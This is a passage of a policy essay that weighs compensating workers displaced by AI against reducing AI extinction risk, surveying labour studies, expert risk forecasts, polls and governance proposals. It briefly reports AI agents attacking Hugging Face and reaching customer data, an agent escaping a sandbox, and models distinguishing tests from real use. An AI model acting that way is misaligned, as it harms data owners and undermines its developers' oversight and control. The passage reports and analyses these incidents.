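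Some places show damage that does not appear in national figures. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. But in the San Francisco Bay Area, such claims rose sharply and stayed high, and they also rose among exposed workers with college degrees. These claimants had jobs and lost them, so they fit Programme J better than the graduates do.

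### What the null results leave open

A study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent only about 4 to 6 percent of their working hours using generative AI, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) tested whether the data could rule out employers having reduced employment by the full amount of time saved. Neither of their two main comparisons could rule this out, although one came close.

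In a workforce of about 160 million, a reduction of 1.4 to 2.2 percent would mean 2.2 to 3.5 million lost jobs, at least 22 times as many as in Programme J. There is no evidence that losses on this scale have happened, and the calculation assumes, among other things, that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure. But "no detectable effect" is still compatible with a very large number of lost jobs.

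Forecasts of job losses go much further than the losses measured so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 20 percent. OpenAI's Sam Altman, as Fairlie and Wu note, has said that AI has displaced fewer workers so far than he expected. A government would greatly exaggerate current losses if it used Amodei's forecast to estimate them, but if it planned only for the measured losses, it would be assuming that AI's effects won't grow.

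### How long the losses last

Competition from Chinese imports has already caused a large, concentrated job shock in the United States. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas whose industries faced more and less of this competition. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to the imports. In a 2021 follow-up, they found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the shock had levelled off. Like most economists, they had expected workers to move to other industries or places.

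Individual workers also lose more than a few months' pay. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men who lost a job of at least three years in a mass layoff went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next twenty years. If the layoff came when national unemployment was above 8 percent, they lost 2.8 years' earnings. For someone earning $70,000, that is $98,000 or $196,000, so the $100,000 in Programme J is about right for established workers in good times but too low for a slump.

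Earnings losses among people starting their careers tend to fade. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian college graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, but almost no less after ten years. That is encouraging for the American graduates whose earnings fell by 13 percent, but the Canadians' prospects improved because the recessions ended. If AI keeps getting better at entry-level work, the job market for the American graduates may not recover.

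Workers also differ in how well they can cope with losing a job. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) puts 37.1 million Americans in highly exposed occupations, 26.5 million of them in occupations with a high average capacity to manage a change of job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) identifies 6.1 million exposed workers with little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs. But a programme like J would probably do more good for a 58-year-old office clerk than for a software engineer with savings, even if both lost $100,000.

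### Deaths after job loss

Some people who lose their jobs die earlier as a result. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records. In the year after men with long service lost their jobs in mass layoffs, their death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, the rates were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, men who lost their jobs at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

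Local economic harm can therefore shorten lives as well as reduce incomes. If J's 100,000 workers would each lose 1 to 1.5 years of life without help, and each victim of C's catastrophe would lose 40 years, then J prevents a loss of life equivalent to 2,500 to 3,750 deaths in the catastrophe. At $13 million per statistical life, preventing that loss is worth about $33 billion to $49 billion, several times the $10 billion in lost income that J was meant to address.

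Programme C's total is still more than 30 times as large, but the comparison of individual claims changes more. Each worker's claim rises from $100,000 to between $425,000 and $590,000. For one inhabitant to have an equally strong claim, C would have to cut each inhabitant's risk of death by between about 1 in 31 and 1 in 22, up from 1 in 130.

These figures are probably too high for most job losses caused by AI. The Pennsylvania workers were long-serving men, many of them in heavy industry, who lost their jobs during a bad recession in a country with patchy health insurance. In Sweden, Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found that men's mortality rose by 44 percent in the first four years after a plant closure, but they found no effect on women, or on men in the longer run. It is also unclear whether money would prevent the deaths, since it doesn't replace a daily routine or workmates. Sullivan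 and von Wachter did find larger increases in mortality among workers whose earnings fell further, which suggests that money would help.

Economic downturns can also save lives. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found in *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024) that American death rates fell during the Great Recession, and fell most where unemployment rose most, partly because the air was cleaner. An estimate of total harm would have to count the lives saved, but there is little reason to expect the same benefit when an insurance company replaces its claims clerks with software.

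### Whether compensation works

The record of compensation after the China shock is poor, which weakens the argument that the country should choose Programme C and compensate the workers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wage income in the affected areas fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by only about $58 per person. Most of that money came from general programmes such as disability and medical benefits. Payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created for people who lose their jobs to imports, rose by about 23 cents per person.

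The programme offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, participants were earning less after four years than similar unemployed workers, partly because many had spent so long in training. People who joined the programme may have had worse prospects to begin with, which weakens the comparison.

Benjamin Hyman found a way around this problem. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so similar workers could get different answers by luck. Those who qualified because they got a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the annual gain had disappeared by the end. For a worker who loses $100,000, that would make up about half the loss.

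Wage insurance also looks promising. Under one part of the programme, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work faster and earned more in the long run, and the insurance paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. It is a good model for helping office workers who have to start again, but it gives nothing to people who can't find another job.

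The government stopped certifying new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance in July 2022, after Congress let the program's authority lapse. A similar program for workers displaced by AI would also require officials to decide which layoffs AI caused. Employers increasingly cite AI when they announce cuts, but SIEPR notes that both economists and industry leaders doubt many of these explanations. Paying everyone who loses a long-held job would avoid that question but cost much more. Compensation is possible, but a government that counts it in favour of C should fund it in the same law.

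### What forecasters say about extinction

AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to calculate. The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Another important source is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) exchanged arguments for several months.

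| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 percent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10 percent |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 percent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
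| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001 percent |

The first two rows show how much wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second answer should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Different researchers received the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. Both questions also include disempowerment, which wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, so neither answer gives the chance of death needed for Programme C's calculation.

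Researchers who answer surveys may not be typical, and averages hide how much their estimates differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Few other risks that governments regulate have such a wide range of expert estimates.

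### Why they disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to act more like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate them.

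The least worried respondents tended to know least about AI safety, though people who are already worried are also more likely to study it. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. Field suggests that explaining such ideas could make disagreements more productive. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged.

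Another project from the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that better explanations wouldn't be enough. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI, whose median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and 11 sceptics, whose median estimate was 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion, the groups understood each other better, but their estimates barely changed. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but found none that would close much of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would transform the world and how hard it would be for people to adapt.

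Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will advance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025 and has gone well beyond it since. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

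Participants who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its risks. A forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right about whether it will kill everyone. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on questions that already had answers and how much existential risk they predicted. Faster progress does leave less time to solve safety problems, though, so risk forecasts that relied on having decades to solve them should probably rise.

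### What the 2026 incidents show

More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. It gives no single probability of catastrophe and describes wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI. According to the report, systems at the time lacked the capabilities this would require, though they were improving at some of them. It also says that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

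A few months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such incidents show that large numbers of AI agents can do serious things that their developers neither wanted nor prevented. Sceptics who thought such behaviour belonged only in science fiction should now be less confident.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about the chance of mass death. The agents reached customer data, which is far short of killing people, and the developer could still shut them down. The agents also may not have wanted power, since a system that pursues an ordinary task too persistently can break rules too. Suppose someone thought there was a 1 percent chance that AI would eventually escape human control, and that incidents like these were twice as likely if it would than if it wouldn't. Seeing them should raise that person's estimate to about 2 percent. That change is important, but it is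 far smaller than the difference between the estimates of sceptics and those of people who are worried.

The incidents can also reduce the risk if companies and governments learn from them, so it is hard to know whether to raise or lower a forecast after a widely noticed near miss.

### The estimates and the two break-even points

Programme C has the larger total if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 390,000. It has to cut the chance by about 1 in 130 for one inhabitant's claim to match one worker's. The next table shows how much of the risk a policy would need to remove to reach each threshold. It treats every estimate as the chance that everyone dies.

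| Estimate of the risk | Share to remove for the larger total | Share to remove to match a worker's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percent (superforecasters, by 2030) | More than all of it | More than all of it |
| 0.38 percent (superforecasters, by 2100) | 1 part in 1,500 | More than all of it |
| 3 percent (specialists, by 2100) | 1 part in 12,000 | 26 percent |
| 5 percent (AI researchers) | 1 part in 20,000 | 15 percent |
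| 10 percent (Evan Hubinger's lower bound, within a decade) | 1 part in 39,000 | 8 percent |

Someone who adds up total harm will nearly always conclude that a policy can reach the first point, unless they consider only the next few years and accept a very low estimate of the risk. The second point is much harder to reach. If the risk is 0.38 percent, even a policy that removed all of it would not give an inhabitant as strong a claim as a displaced worker's. If the risk is 5 percent, a policy would have to remove nearly a sixth of it, or between about two-thirds and nine-tenths if the job losses shortened lives as much as they did in Pennsylvania.

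But a government needs to know how far its policy would reduce the risk, and that is even less certain than the risk itself. None of these surveys included a question about how much a particular law would help. Estimating that requires forecasting what would happen with and without the law, including whether companies would comply and whether developers elsewhere would carry on regardless. Some safety measures might increase the risk, for instance by holding back the most careful developers. Shulman and Thornley's estimate for their package is one of the few that anyone has tried to defend in detail.

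A person's choice of programme should therefore depend on how much of the risk a policy would remove, as well as on how large they think the risk is. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 10 percent but thinks a proposed audit law would remove only 1 part in 100,000 of it. The law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million, and Programme J would have the larger total. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.38 percent, but expects the same law to remove 1 percent of it, would expect the law to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 26,000 and should choose the law.

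## Who decides now, and what the public wants

Neither the pessimist nor the sceptic is likely to decide whether the audit law passes. A few AI companies now decide which powerful models to build and release, and employers decide whether to replace their staff with them. Governments could overrule both, but in the United States they seldom do.

### Companies and the risk of catastrophe

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". No American law required it to stop, or to get anyone's permission before starting again. California makes large developers publish safety plans, but the developers choose their own thresholds.

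On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two men wrote that building smarter AI is still imperative. They think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they didn't suggest a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

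They did suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower numbers mean better predictions. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four words. In general, perplexity is exp(L), where the loss L is the average of −ln(p) and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.

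Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before. Each company would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He published OpenAI's own figures even though he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

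Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss measures only what a model learns in its first stage of training. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it skills such as writing code. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and, if used as a limit, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Limiting loss would be like limiting engine size to control the speed of cars, since manufacturers could still make the cars faster by making them lighter.

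A better measure wouldn't settle who enforces the limit. Under Pachocki's plan, each company could adopt the common limits for itself, so a company that wanted to release a model would also judge whether its own safeguards were good enough.

### A slowdown in court

Companies that try to slow down together may be breaking the law. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

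The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control safety. Each subscriber has little money at stake, but the complaint about private agreements is serious, because executives can agree to a slowdown and later abandon it without anyone else getting a vote.

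However, a company that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. In July, senior employees from several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a worldwide effort. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

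President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He has since said he will form a task force and appoint an "AI czar". The federal government could make a slowdown lawful and binding, but for now Trump opposes one. People in other countries would face the same catastrophe but can't vote in US elections.

### Who decides about jobs

American employers rarely need anyone's consent to replace workers with software. Those with at least 100 employees generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If a unionised employer closes part of its business for purely economic reasons, it has to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but usually not over the closure itself. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

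Some unions have won much more through collective bargaining. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their contract prevents studios from forcing them to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce their credit. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. The contract they ratified the following February keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and protects jobs when ports bring in new machinery.

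Both groups could shut down an industry by walking out. Few bookkeepers can do that, and graduates who can't find work have no employer to strike against. Collective bargaining therefore largely leaves out the young people who seem to have lost the most in the American payroll data. It also largely leaves out workers abroad, such as call-centre staff who lose a contract when an American bank buys a chatbot.

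Legislatures can reach people whom unions can't. Congress could pass Senator Wyden's bill on unemployment benefits or tax the gains from automation. But a law that mentions workers may still give them little power, as with the union seats on SB 53's advisory body.

Local authorities control some of the land and water that data centres need, though they can't stop a distant company from automating its offices. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data centre after residents objected. The residents' opposition didn't stop the project, but it led the developer to pursue it outside the city limits, with a design that used less water.

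Support for a data centre can also depend on fairly small costs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people supported building one in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

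Catastrophic risk is now an issue in city politics too. A photograph published with *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows campaigners outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety on 5 October. But a city has much less control over a model trained elsewhere than over a building site within its limits.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

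Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to four 2026 polls with slightly different questions: Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | People questioned | Subject of the question | Too fast |
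|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | Registered voters | Use of AI | About 60 percent |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Adults | AI's advance | 63 percent |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Americans | AI's advance | 71 percent |
| AP-NORC | September | Adults | AI's development | 64 percent |

These figures don't show that concern surged after September's warnings. In Pew's February survey, 16 percent of people said they weren't sure, whereas 99 percent of respondents in AP-NORC's September survey answered too fast, about right or too slow. Among people who gave an opinion, about 75 percent in February and about 65 percent in September thought AI was moving too fast. That isn't good evidence that concern fell, because unsure people may choose "about right" when they have no other way to express doubt.

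AP-NORC also found that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is one of Trump's main reasons for opposing a slowdown. They interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose greatest concern about AI is job losses, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

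The poll is good evidence that Americans want the government to deal with both harms. But respondents could call both goals very important without having to choose between them, so the poll doesn't show whether they would fund Programme J or Programme C.

Quinnipiac's polls in 2026 also found concern about both. In March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. In September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data included that result in a November comparison of five surveys of Americans, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. We can't tell from the two Quinnipiac figures which harm worries people more, since someone can expect job losses without being worried, or worry about extinction while thinking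 it unlikely.

The public also doubts that the government will handle AI well. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had changed little since 2023. AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few adults thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### Whether opinion has moved

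Whether people rank immediate or existential harms from AI first depends on whether they are judging likelihood or severity. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms. Both groups rated existential harms as less likely than economic ones but greater in impact. Immediate harms also ranked first on likelihood in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Earlier surveys often gave the impression that people cared more about immediate harms than about extinction, which can be misleading because the order changes when people judge severity.

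Many people were already concerned about losing control of AI before the alarm of 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of respondents in various polls had this concern. In its own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs. The higher figure in Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent, is not directly comparable with the 60 percent because it covers only Americans and concerns human survival rather than loss of control. American fear of extinction may well have grown, but being confident of that would require polls that asked similar samples the same question before and after September.

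Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to making people choose between the two harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

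The researchers are campaigners who want to build public demand for AI regulation, and they designed their test to find messages that would persuade people to sign a petition or contact a representative, not to learn which harm people want the government to prevent first. Someone who considers extinction far worse than unemployment might still be more moved by a message about jobs, because it sounds more believable. The wording also affected the results, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

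Their focus groups also cast some doubt on the strategy. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. A campaign that uses fear of unemployment to win support for laws to prevent extinction could leave workers with very little. Unlike Sterri and Skjelbred's plan, it doesn't depend on anyone losing a job, but displaced workers who sign the petition might reasonably expect financial help from it.

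### A thousand people and a chatbot

Polls mostly record quick opinions. Citizens' assemblies and similar exercises give people more time to hear evidence and argue. Organizers usually select participants at random so that they resemble the wider population.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, or list of principles, for an AI model to follow. The group was representative by age, gender, income and geography. Researchers then trained an experimental model on the public's principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about 50 percent and put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The experimental model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

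Abiri, a law professor, complains that Anthropic then ignored the exercise. The 79-page constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026 doesn't mention it. His criticism is a little too strong, because *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. But one clause gives a thousand people very little influence. The 50 percent figure doesn't prove that the public rejected half of Anthropic's principles, since participants may never have considered some of them.

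The participants were choosing how a chatbot should behave, not how much catastrophic risk a company may create. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative, but they are also limited because the company uses them only to inform its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but its members don't represent the public.

In a European study, *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists over two rounds in mid-2024. Most thought the EU should establish tools for public participation, such as citizens' panels, but they were less confident that it would. When the experts ranked priorities for AI governance, transparent and trustworthy systems came first and citizen participation came last. One participant thought it more important to create institutions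 that could use the public's advice. Eighty percent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, though only one of the 19 people in that round worked in industry.

Random selection is particularly weak at representing people who suffer local economic harm. In the running example, one inhabitant in 3,000 is a displaced worker, so an assembly of 1,000 people would have about a 72 percent chance of including none of them. Organisers could reserve seats for displaced workers or invite them as witnesses. Reserved seats would give these workers more say than their share of the population would. The theory of proportional say supports this, although equal selection avoids it.

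### From advice to binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation has handed over. They based it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much control passes from driver to machine. The examples in this table apply the Democracy Levels to the kind of limit that Altman and Brockman want.

| Level | The public's role | Example |
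|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company sets the limit |
| L1 | Advises | A citizens' assembly recommends a limit, and the company decides what to do with it |
| L2 | Drafts the decision | The assembly writes the limit, and the company adopts it unless it amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company has to adopt the assembly's limit if it is feasible |
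| L4 | Decides automatically when a condition is met | An assembly meets before any model passes a set score, and its decision binds the company |
| L5 | Controls the process too | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work, with checks on one another |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's exercise as arguably L1. By the same standard, OpenAI's proposal is at L0 until someone outside the companies has a formal role in setting the limits.

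A higher level isn't always better, because a company could bind itself to a badly informed decision. Ovadya and colleagues would therefore also assess the quality of the process, including whether participants are representative and well informed. The organisation has to be able to carry out the decision, and the public has to trust the process enough to accept it.

They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of consulting them. Both local economic harm and catastrophic risk can meet those conditions. Their examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release and whether AI agents may replace human workers. It would be more practical for an assembly to decide how a country should compensate whole occupations that AI displaces than to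 approve every purchase of accounting software, which few people would want.

### Secrets and technical judgment

Some decisions about catastrophic risk are hard to make in public. An assembly deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon might need to see instructions that regulators want to keep secret. Companies also know their models best, and an engineer who finds a dangerous fault can't wait months for a citizens' assembly to meet. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, 81 percent of the experts thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

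Ovadya and colleagues accept that developers have better access to the facts and can act faster than regulators, but they see this as a reason to build democratic processes inside companies as well as governments. They admit that such processes can be slow and hope better methods will speed them up. Democratic processes may work for broad rules about a model's behaviour, but the case for them is less convincing during an emergency, when the company needs authority to switch something off immediately and explain later.

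Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the companies deserve that trust. Anthropic acknowledges on the page for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. It plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This could let outsiders check secret work without publishing it, though the evaluators would be more independent if Anthropic couldn't choose or remove them.

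The public can decide how much risk is acceptable without seeing technical secrets. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Appointed commissioners chose that number, but a citizens' assembly could have understood and debated it, and left engineers to check whether each reactor met it.

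The same division of labour would be harder for AI. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves to estimate how often they fail. If an assembly set a ceiling on AI risk, however, whoever chose the official risk estimate could still decide whether the ceiling was met. The assembly might do better to set rules that don't depend on one probability, such as requiring a company to prove it can shut a model down, and to decide who must bear the burden when experts are unsure.

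Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts wanted technology companies to manage the risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group preferred international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations, a set of answers that includes bodies with very different levels of democratic authority.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Because they required both, neither scientists nor the public could authorise superintelligence alone. The statement didn't define strong buy-in. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI is moving too fast, but this doesn't show that they want a ban, and it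 isn't evidence of whether people elsewhere would consent to superintelligence.

Abiri argues more generally that publishing a company's principles is not the same as giving the public authority over them. He uses Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense to show that even a well-intentioned company is a poor substitute for public institutions. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri concludes that such questions should be settled by legislatures, treaties and the public rather than by one chief executive.

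The dispute also shows that public authority can be less cautious than a company. The department, which answered to an elected president, wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic did. Abiri could reply that an executive agency's demand is a poor substitute for a law passed after open debate, but a legislature might have sided with the department too. Someone who wants public authorisation because people have a right to decide could accept that result, but someone who wants it only to reduce catastrophic risk would need evidence that the public would choose the safer policy.
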